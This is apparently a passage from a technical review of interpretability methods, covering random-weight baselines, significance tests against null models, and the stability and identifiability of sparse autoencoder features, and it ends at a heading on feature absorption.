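With nuisance labels on a smaller development set, a researcher can leave the training texts alone and choose among finished probes. Klein chose the probe that did best on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. Another option is to erase the nuisance first, by removing the directions that separate texts with and without it inside each target class. The table gives CF_N for the chosen probe, with the change in AUROC in brackets:

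| Setting | Most accurate probe | Best where target and nuisance disagree | Same rule, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Service and food, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| Occupation and gender, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Occupation and gender, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.02 (−0.002) |

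The loss of accuracy is tiny, but the researcher has to know which nuisance variable to label. Erasing food sentiment, for example, does not remove any effect of review length.

Edits that change only the nuisance provide the most direct evidence but take the most work to produce. Klein used two language models to check the edits, and only 41 per cent of those for restaurant reviews passed both checks, which left 86 pairs. Compared with human labels, the two checkers together rejected 84 per cent of the failed edits, but also half of the successful ones. For product reviews, two other language models rechecked a sample of the accepted negation edits and marked 12 to 22 per cent as wrong. Most of the errors were in edits that added a negation, for example by replacing "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary".

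## What an untrained network shows under the same method

A random-network baseline randomises the network's weights but keeps the method, texts and labels the same. Control tasks randomise the labels, and Noël's random signs scramble the direction. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the method also finds the concept there, finding it in the trained network is no evidence that the network learned it in training.

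In the politeness example, suppose a probe on the trained model classifies 90 per cent of requests correctly and a probe on a copy with random weights classifies 88 per cent correctly. The random copy also gives each word its own vector, so a probe can detect "please" in it. The result is then weak evidence about the effect of training. The trained model may still use politeness, since a model can use information already in the text. A large gap would not show that the model uses politeness either, because training might only have made "please" easier to detect.

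### Untrained encoders in early probing

An early example comes from Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed recurrent networks for part of speech and for 1,327 finer tags (CCG supertags) that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. They compared networks trained on tasks such as translation and next-word prediction with untrained ones. The table gives the best layer's accuracy in per cent, for probes trained on all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences. The last column gives the score of a rule that assigns each word its most common tag.

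| Tags | Labelled sentences used | Best trained network | Untrained network | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind on part of speech, but with 1 per cent of them it did worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from an activation, and these probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' lead on tags therefore cannot come from encoding the neighbouring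 words better.

The baseline also changed the interpretation of differences between layers. Earlier work had found that probes predicted part of speech more accurately from the first layer of translation networks than from the second. The untrained network showed the same pattern (93.8 against 90.3 per cent), so the difference may come from the network's design rather than from learning to translate. Training can also lower a probe's score. Networks trained to reproduce their input reached at most 93.1 per cent on part of speech, slightly below the untrained network's 93.8.

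### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's classification. The simplest version is the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is similar but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.

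In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, even when every layer was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. A map that neatly outlines a bird may therefore not explain how the network classified the image, because the outline can come from the photograph alone.

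Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. With random weights, their maps still looked like the bird, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map. The multiplication explains part of the resemblance, because where a pixel is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the product is zero whatever the network computes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that saliency maps from a trained and a random network can match for two reasons. The method's output may not depend on the network, or both networks may respond to the same part of the image. The second reason is plausible for pictures of a single digit, where the digit is the only thing to highlight.

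An experiment to separate the two explanations used images that contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, the network had to classify one of two photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The trained network's maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while the random network's highlighted both.

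The evidence consists of example maps rather than a measure of similarity, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the network. Still, if a random network gives the same map of a bird as the original, the original map is no evidence of what the trained network learned about birds.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the baseline to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input to the first layer.

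| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random, but the same whenever a token occurs |
| Step 0 | the model's own weights before training | the model's own before training |
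| Control | trained | a new random vector at every occurrence |

They trained SAEs on the residual stream with 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activation has numbers, and the SAE kept only the 32 strongest entries for each activation. For each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random and computed an automated interpretability score known as fuzzing:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads texts on which the latent is most active and writes a description.
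2. The researchers mark tokens in a set of texts. In some texts these are tokens on which the latent is active, and in others they are tokens on which it is not.
3. The language model receives the description and the marked texts, and judges which texts have the right tokens marked.
4. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues also published details of 16 latents from each version of this model, two drawn at random from each of eight layers. Averaging their scores, and a second measure called token entropy, gives the following:

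| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each average covers only eight latents, so small differences mean little. Still, the scores alone are not enough to identify the trained model, and in the later layers its latents scored lower than all the others except the control's.

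Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens in the texts that activate it most. It is zero if all of the activity falls on one token. In the later layers, token entropy clearly separates the trained model from the random ones. One latent from layer 24 of a fully random network activated only on the word "vegetables", so its entropy was zero. It scored 0.96 because a description that names the word makes judging easy. A latent from layer 16 of the trained model activated on many different numbers in addresses and formal documents. Its entropy was 0.41, and its score was almost the same, at 0.957.

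Entropy alone does not measure meaning, since it was highest in the control, whose latents are unrelated to the text. It is more informative when combined with the scores. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues regard entropy as a preliminary measure of how abstract a latent is, and it would miss an abstract latent that was active on only one token.

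Even a description that makes little sense can score highly. The language model described one latent in a fully random network as "Polite expressions of gratitude", and this description scored 0.946. In the published examples, the latent is active on the letters "cou", as in "couple", and none of the texts expresses gratitude.

The score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried a dictionary only twice the size of the activation, with four active entries. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard dictionary, but its latents scored about the same.

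Reconstruction measures did not reliably separate trained from random networks either. Another common test replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts text. This test makes no sense for a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

In the models where Heap and colleagues checked, the overlap persisted when they changed the dictionary size and when they used ten times as much training text. But all the models came from the Pythia family, and one language model wrote and judged all the descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

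### Why random networks look interpretable

Heap and colleagues' two explanations are that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text, or that they may create more of it.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few dictionary vectors, the columns of D, with mostly zero strengths z and some noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

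x = Dz + noise

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The second line has the same form as the first. Only the dictionary vectors differ, so the strengths are just as sparse. Text is extremely sparse in this sense, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. If "please" always enters the network as the same vector, a random matrix always maps it to the same output vector, and an SAE can give "please" its own latent.

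Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also tested small MLPs with random weights. In the simplest case, they drew values for three features that were usually small and occasionally very large, then compressed each set of three values into two numbers. When plotted, these inputs formed three arms, one for each feature. The arms were still visible after the inputs passed through a random MLP, but fewer points lay between them. This suggests that the network had made the structure sparser.

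A larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE needed far fewer active entries to rebuild these inputs than to rebuild Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. After both passed through a random MLP, the difference was small, which suggests that a random MLP makes even noise fairly sparse. GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, also became easier to rebuild sparsely after a random MLP.

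Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers, but the interpretability scores must come mostly from preservation. Sparsity created from noise has no connection with the words, so no description of the text could predict it. The control likewise scores at chance because its embeddings are new at every occurrence, so its activations contain no information about which words the text contains. This shows that the scoring procedure does not give every latent a high score, but a network can beat the control just by giving each word a consistent vector.

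### Where trained and random networks differ clearly

According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This may be compatible with the Pythia results, where the random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to describe.

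Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from transformers with random weights. Heap and colleagues attribute this to the data. Many concepts in language are rare and depend on particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be rare. A simpler reason may be that no single move in a game record contains the position of the pieces, so a network has to work it out from many moves. The same is true of the Othello board, which probes also read far better from trained networks than from random ones. On this account, a random network does well only when the concept is close to the identity of a token, because it has not learned the computation that other concepts require.

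One could also object that SAEs work correctly on a random network. Heap and colleagues grant that such a network performs a basic computation, preserving or strengthening the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this faithfully. The latent for "vegetables" does detect an activation pattern that the word causes. This is Yona and Greenfeld's second explanation, that the method is sensitive to the network but the trained and random networks have something in common. The mistake would be to cite the latent's score as evidence that the model learned a concept.

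### A significance test against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed the network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence at every layer. They then computed the principal components of these averages, the main directions in which they vary, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, without correction for multiple tests. A probe trained on the same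 activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is probably real, because averaging a random network's activations over a sentence gives roughly a record of which words the sentence contains, and words such as "wonderful" or "boring" do predict sentiment. The correction would not remove this effect, but a comparison with other random networks would.

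The paper therefore proposes a significance test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and obtains a result T, such as a probe's accuracy, then applies it to B random networks and counts how many do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks with a result of at least T) / (B + 1)

If a probe is right for 85 per cent of reviews on the trained network, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks also reach 85 per cent, then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

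The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

| Property | Model | Compared with chance or simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | large effect at every layer | no layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | large effect | only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | large effect | significantly better by the final layers |

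BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger study might find a significant difference. According to the paper, layers that fail the part-of-speech test may also still contain plenty of information about parts of speech. The test measures only what the trained network adds, and much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

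Dead-salmon results can remain even when the comparison networks are fully random, although the paper says they cannot. At a threshold of 5 per cent, up to one random network in twenty will still pass. A researcher who tests twelve layers and reports the best one also needs to correct for having chosen among them.

### Choosing what to randomise

A network with random weights is one kind of null model, meaning a comparison system that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others and asks researchers to report which they used. Their choice determines what a difference would mean:

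| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Layers random, trained embeddings kept | Do the trained layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| An early checkpoint from training | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| The same design trained on shuffled labels | Does the result depend on the true relation between inputs and labels? |
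| Trained network, shuffled labels for the probe | Is the relation between activations and labels stronger than chance? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |

The experiment with places shows why the second row differs from the first. The researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A linear probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude at the embeddings, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. It explained more after the trained layers. Training had produced the embeddings too, so the comparison isolates what the layers contribute and cannot show how much of the geography the model learned.

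Randomising one block gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, so a method may fail there because of this disruption rather than because the block contained the concept.

Adebayo and colleagues used the fifth null model as a second test of saliency maps. They trained networks on images of digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although these networks had learned no general connection between a digit's shape and its label. A network with random weights could not have isolated the effect of that connection, because it also differs from a trained network in everything else that training changes, including the size of the weights.

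The size of a random network's weights can affect the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised networks, whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, often resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 network did. A researcher who used only the step 0 weights might mistake a difference in scale for something the model had learned.

Rotation is useless as a null model for linear probes. A rotation Q turns the activation h into Qh, and a probe can rotate its own direction w in the same way:

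(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

Rotating the activations doesn't change how well an ideal probe does, because its weights can rotate with them and give identical scores. An SAE can also rebuild the activations equally well, since its dictionary vectors can rotate too. But a claim that a particular neuron stands for a concept should fail after a rotation, because each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones.

Many of these comparisons need little computing time, but SAEs are an exception. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one A100 GPU for each version of their largest model. With a single random network, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least twenty random networks, which would take about 1,400 hours.

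## Whether a sparse dictionary recovers the model's features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a model's features still have to decide in advance what form a feature takes, even though SAEs need no labels or contrasting example texts and so seem to avoid starting from the researcher's concepts. An SAE also produces a dictionary whatever it is trained on, even a network with random weights, so getting a dictionary is not evidence that its entries match units the model uses.

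### Assumptions in place of labels

An SAE assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has, roughly how many can be active at once, and which texts the training activations come from.

An example from an online forum shows how these assumptions can hide the variables a model uses. The model draws animals using fifty variables, but the SAE trained on its activations has latents such as "giraffe". Suppose the variables include neck length and leg length, their directions are all at right angles to each other, and a giraffe has a strength of 1 on all fifty. A dictionary with one entry per variable rebuilds the giraffe's activation perfectly, with a penalty of 50. A dictionary with one entry per animal does the same with a single strength of √50, so its penalty is about 7.1. If the dictionary has room for every animal in the training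 data, training will favour one entry per animal.

The latent would be active only on giraffes, and the researcher would find it easy to name "giraffe". But the later layers of this model use neck length, not "giraffe", so the latent would not help predict what the model draws when the neck length is a giraffe's and everything else is a horse's.

Features may also not be directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mention earlier work on the days of the week in GPT-2, where the activations rebuilt from one cluster of latents form a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with vectors that point to different parts of it, but no single vector gives the position on the circle, and there are many ways to choose them.

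### Features planted in synthetic data

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from features they had chosen (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths, so the data had the form that an SAE assumes. They also gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

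They measured reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the activations)

and measured recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the closest entry in the dictionary.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps exactly the k strongest entries for each activation, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

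In a more realistic version, the most common feature occurred in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs now explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

A large dictionary can reconstruct vectors well without containing the right features because its entries can be combined in so many ways. For a typical vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the part along that direction removes 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of the squared length. Twenty steps that each removed the same share of what remained would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8 per cent, even though none of the directions was a true feature. An SAE's encoder does worse because it has to choose all its entries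 in a single step, but the wrong dictionary can still explain 71 per cent.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, which uses synthetic data with more realistic correlations between features. With 20 active entries, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. So the poor recovery depends on the design. On a real model, however, a researcher sees only the explained variance, and this was the same for the design that recovered 43 per cent of the features and the designs that recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

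### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used baselines. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network, whereas these baselines keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the dictionary vectors are random and never change.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
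- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine which activations trigger each latent are random and never change, while the thresholds and the dictionary vectors can learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs, each with 73,728 latents, on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For sparse probing, they looked for the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as a person's profession, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. For editing, they replaced some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for another city, such as "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

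For the BatchTopK design at layer 12, the results were:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the one for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline comes this close on all three tests.

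Editing scores should also be compared with 0.5 rather than 0, because an edit that does nothing never changes the intended attribute but always preserves the others, and so scores about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is therefore a poor result. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet still scored 0.485 for editing. The baselines come close to trained SAEs at these layers mainly because hardly any of the edits work.

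Trained SAEs were often significantly better than the baselines, even with only three random seeds per version. Across two designs, three layers and five versions of the baselines, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

Much therefore depends on whether the Soft-Frozen Decoder's vectors are close to random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such vectors cannot line up with real features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting vectors.

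But a dictionary vector can be useful without lining up with a feature completely. Let r be the random starting vector and f a feature's direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The vector

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

also has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training can therefore give every entry a learned part about 29 times as large as one would expect by chance. The random parts add noise to the reconstruction, but an edit that adds d still moves the activation along f.

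Tightening the limit does not remove the learned part, which can still have a length of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, when the minimum cosine is 0.95. At that setting, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are insensitive to what the dictionary has learned, but one would expect the same result if the learned parts account for most of the performance.

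The Soft-Frozen Decoder's encoder is also trained. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the interpretability score measures only how well a description predicts that activity, so a high score is unsurprising. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer test of the score, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7.

The Frozen Decoder's sparse probing result is stronger evidence because its dictionary vectors really are random, although in this version they were drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. Its encoder could still learn, and the test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, so some latent is likely to do well. Researchers should therefore not cite a high probing score as evidence that the dictionary vectors match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as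 a rejection of SAEs themselves.

### The same data with a different random seed

If an SAE recovers a model's features, retraining the SAE should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched the same two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

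By this measure, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Increasing the dictionary size or the number of active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

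Unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had very clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest available match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would not have found the citation latent.

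In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences to the loss having many local optima, so that where training ends depends on where it starts. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the others. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About half the latents were stable and a tenth unstable.

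Switching off a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and 38.9 per cent of their descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in largely the same subspace, though their individual directions differ, much as two maps can cover the same town with grids drawn at different angles. To show that this can happen, they built artificial activations from 80 unrestricted features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

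This makes it less likely that unstable latents are just noise. But the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 60 per cent of the activation space, so we learn little about what a latent represents from knowing that it lies there. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial example does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

The design of the SAE affects stability considerably. For dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the same GPT-2 layer, the results included:

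| Design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-strengths penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

So the design that best recovered planted features was the least stable of these on GPT-2. Longer training did not fully solve this, since about 8 per cent of TopK latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained more stable SAEs, without losing explained variance, by initializing a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often across many runs.

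In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can often predict a latent's stability from a single run, which takes much less compute than comparing several. On Pythia 70M, a classifier using six simple statistics separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a latent's dictionary vector was to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

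They also found that stability depended heavily on the number of active entries. About 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active entries, 56 per cent with 128 and only 3 per cent with 256. With 256, most latents were almost never active, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable. An activation in this model has only 512 numbers, so a sum of 256 directions is hardly sparse.

Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still have high interpretability scores. But stability across seeds cannot reveal an error common to every run. The SAEs in the animal example could all learn a "giraffe" latent because they share the assumption that favors "giraffe" as a description.

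### Designs that aim for identifiability

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn identifiability, meaning that the evidence singles out one explanation, into a condition on SAEs. A design is nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data always give nearly the same dictionary D and nearly the same strengths z:

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

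‖z(h) − Πz′(h)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation h

Here D′ and z′ belong to the second SAE, Π reorders its entries to match the first SAE's and flips their signs where necessary, and the two values of ε are tolerances. Researchers can test this condition without knowing the true features. An SAE that fails it cannot reliably recover them, but one that meets it might still learn the same wrong features every time.

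The second line is needed because even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the strengths open. Take a dictionary with three entries in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

The activation (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃. Both sums use two dictionary entries and reconstruct the activation exactly. If d₁ stands for "request", d₂ for "the word *please*" and d₃ for the two together, an SAE that used the first sum would activate "request" and "please" on a text where an SAE that used the second would activate "request" and the combination.

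Nelson and colleagues change the TopK design in three ways. They allow negative strengths, because an SAE limited to positive ones often needs two opposite entries for a single direction. They add a penalty that keeps entries likely to be active together nearly at right angles, which would discourage the overlap between d₃ and the other two. They also use an encoder that refines its choice of entries over several steps.

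Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data show why a single step may not be enough. If an encoder only measures how far an activation extends along each of the 3,200 true directions, a typical active feature gives a value of about 1. An inactive feature should give 0, but its direction overlaps slightly with those of the 20 active features, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would therefore exceed 1 by chance, so an SAE can have the right dictionary and still activate the wrong entries.

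On their own synthetic data with independent random features, Nelson and colleagues' three changes together almost solved the problem. The average cosine between matched dictionary entries rose from 0.606 to 0.999. On Pythia 160M, the results were mixed:

| Design | Squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
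| With the penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the multi-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of entries active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in at least one. Allowing negative strengths improved stability the most. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than the ordinary TopK design. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. They also prove that SAEs become nearly identifiable under certain conditions, including low reconstruction error and sufficiently varied combinations of features, but a real model may not meet these conditions.

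### The size of the dictionary

Changing the size of the dictionary changes which latents it contains. Leask and colleagues studied this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. They call a latent novel if adding it reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, because it contributes information the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it increases the error, they call it a reconstruction latent, because it duplicates something the smaller SAE already has. The researcher can then use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

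Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classified a latent as novel if its dictionary vector had a cosine below 0.7 with every dictionary vector in the smaller SAE. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel relative to an SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts with this phrase, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just grouping it more coarsely.

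Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single latent. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

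To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each vector. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

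The meta-SAE result shows that many latents have meaningful parts, but not that those parts are the model's units. Like the original SAE, the meta-SAE assumes that each vector is a sparse sum, and the analyst chooses its size. It explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the dictionary vectors. A direction for Einstein could share a component with a direction for science because the two are related, even if later layers use the Einstein direction as a whole. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the right units. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

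### Feature absorption

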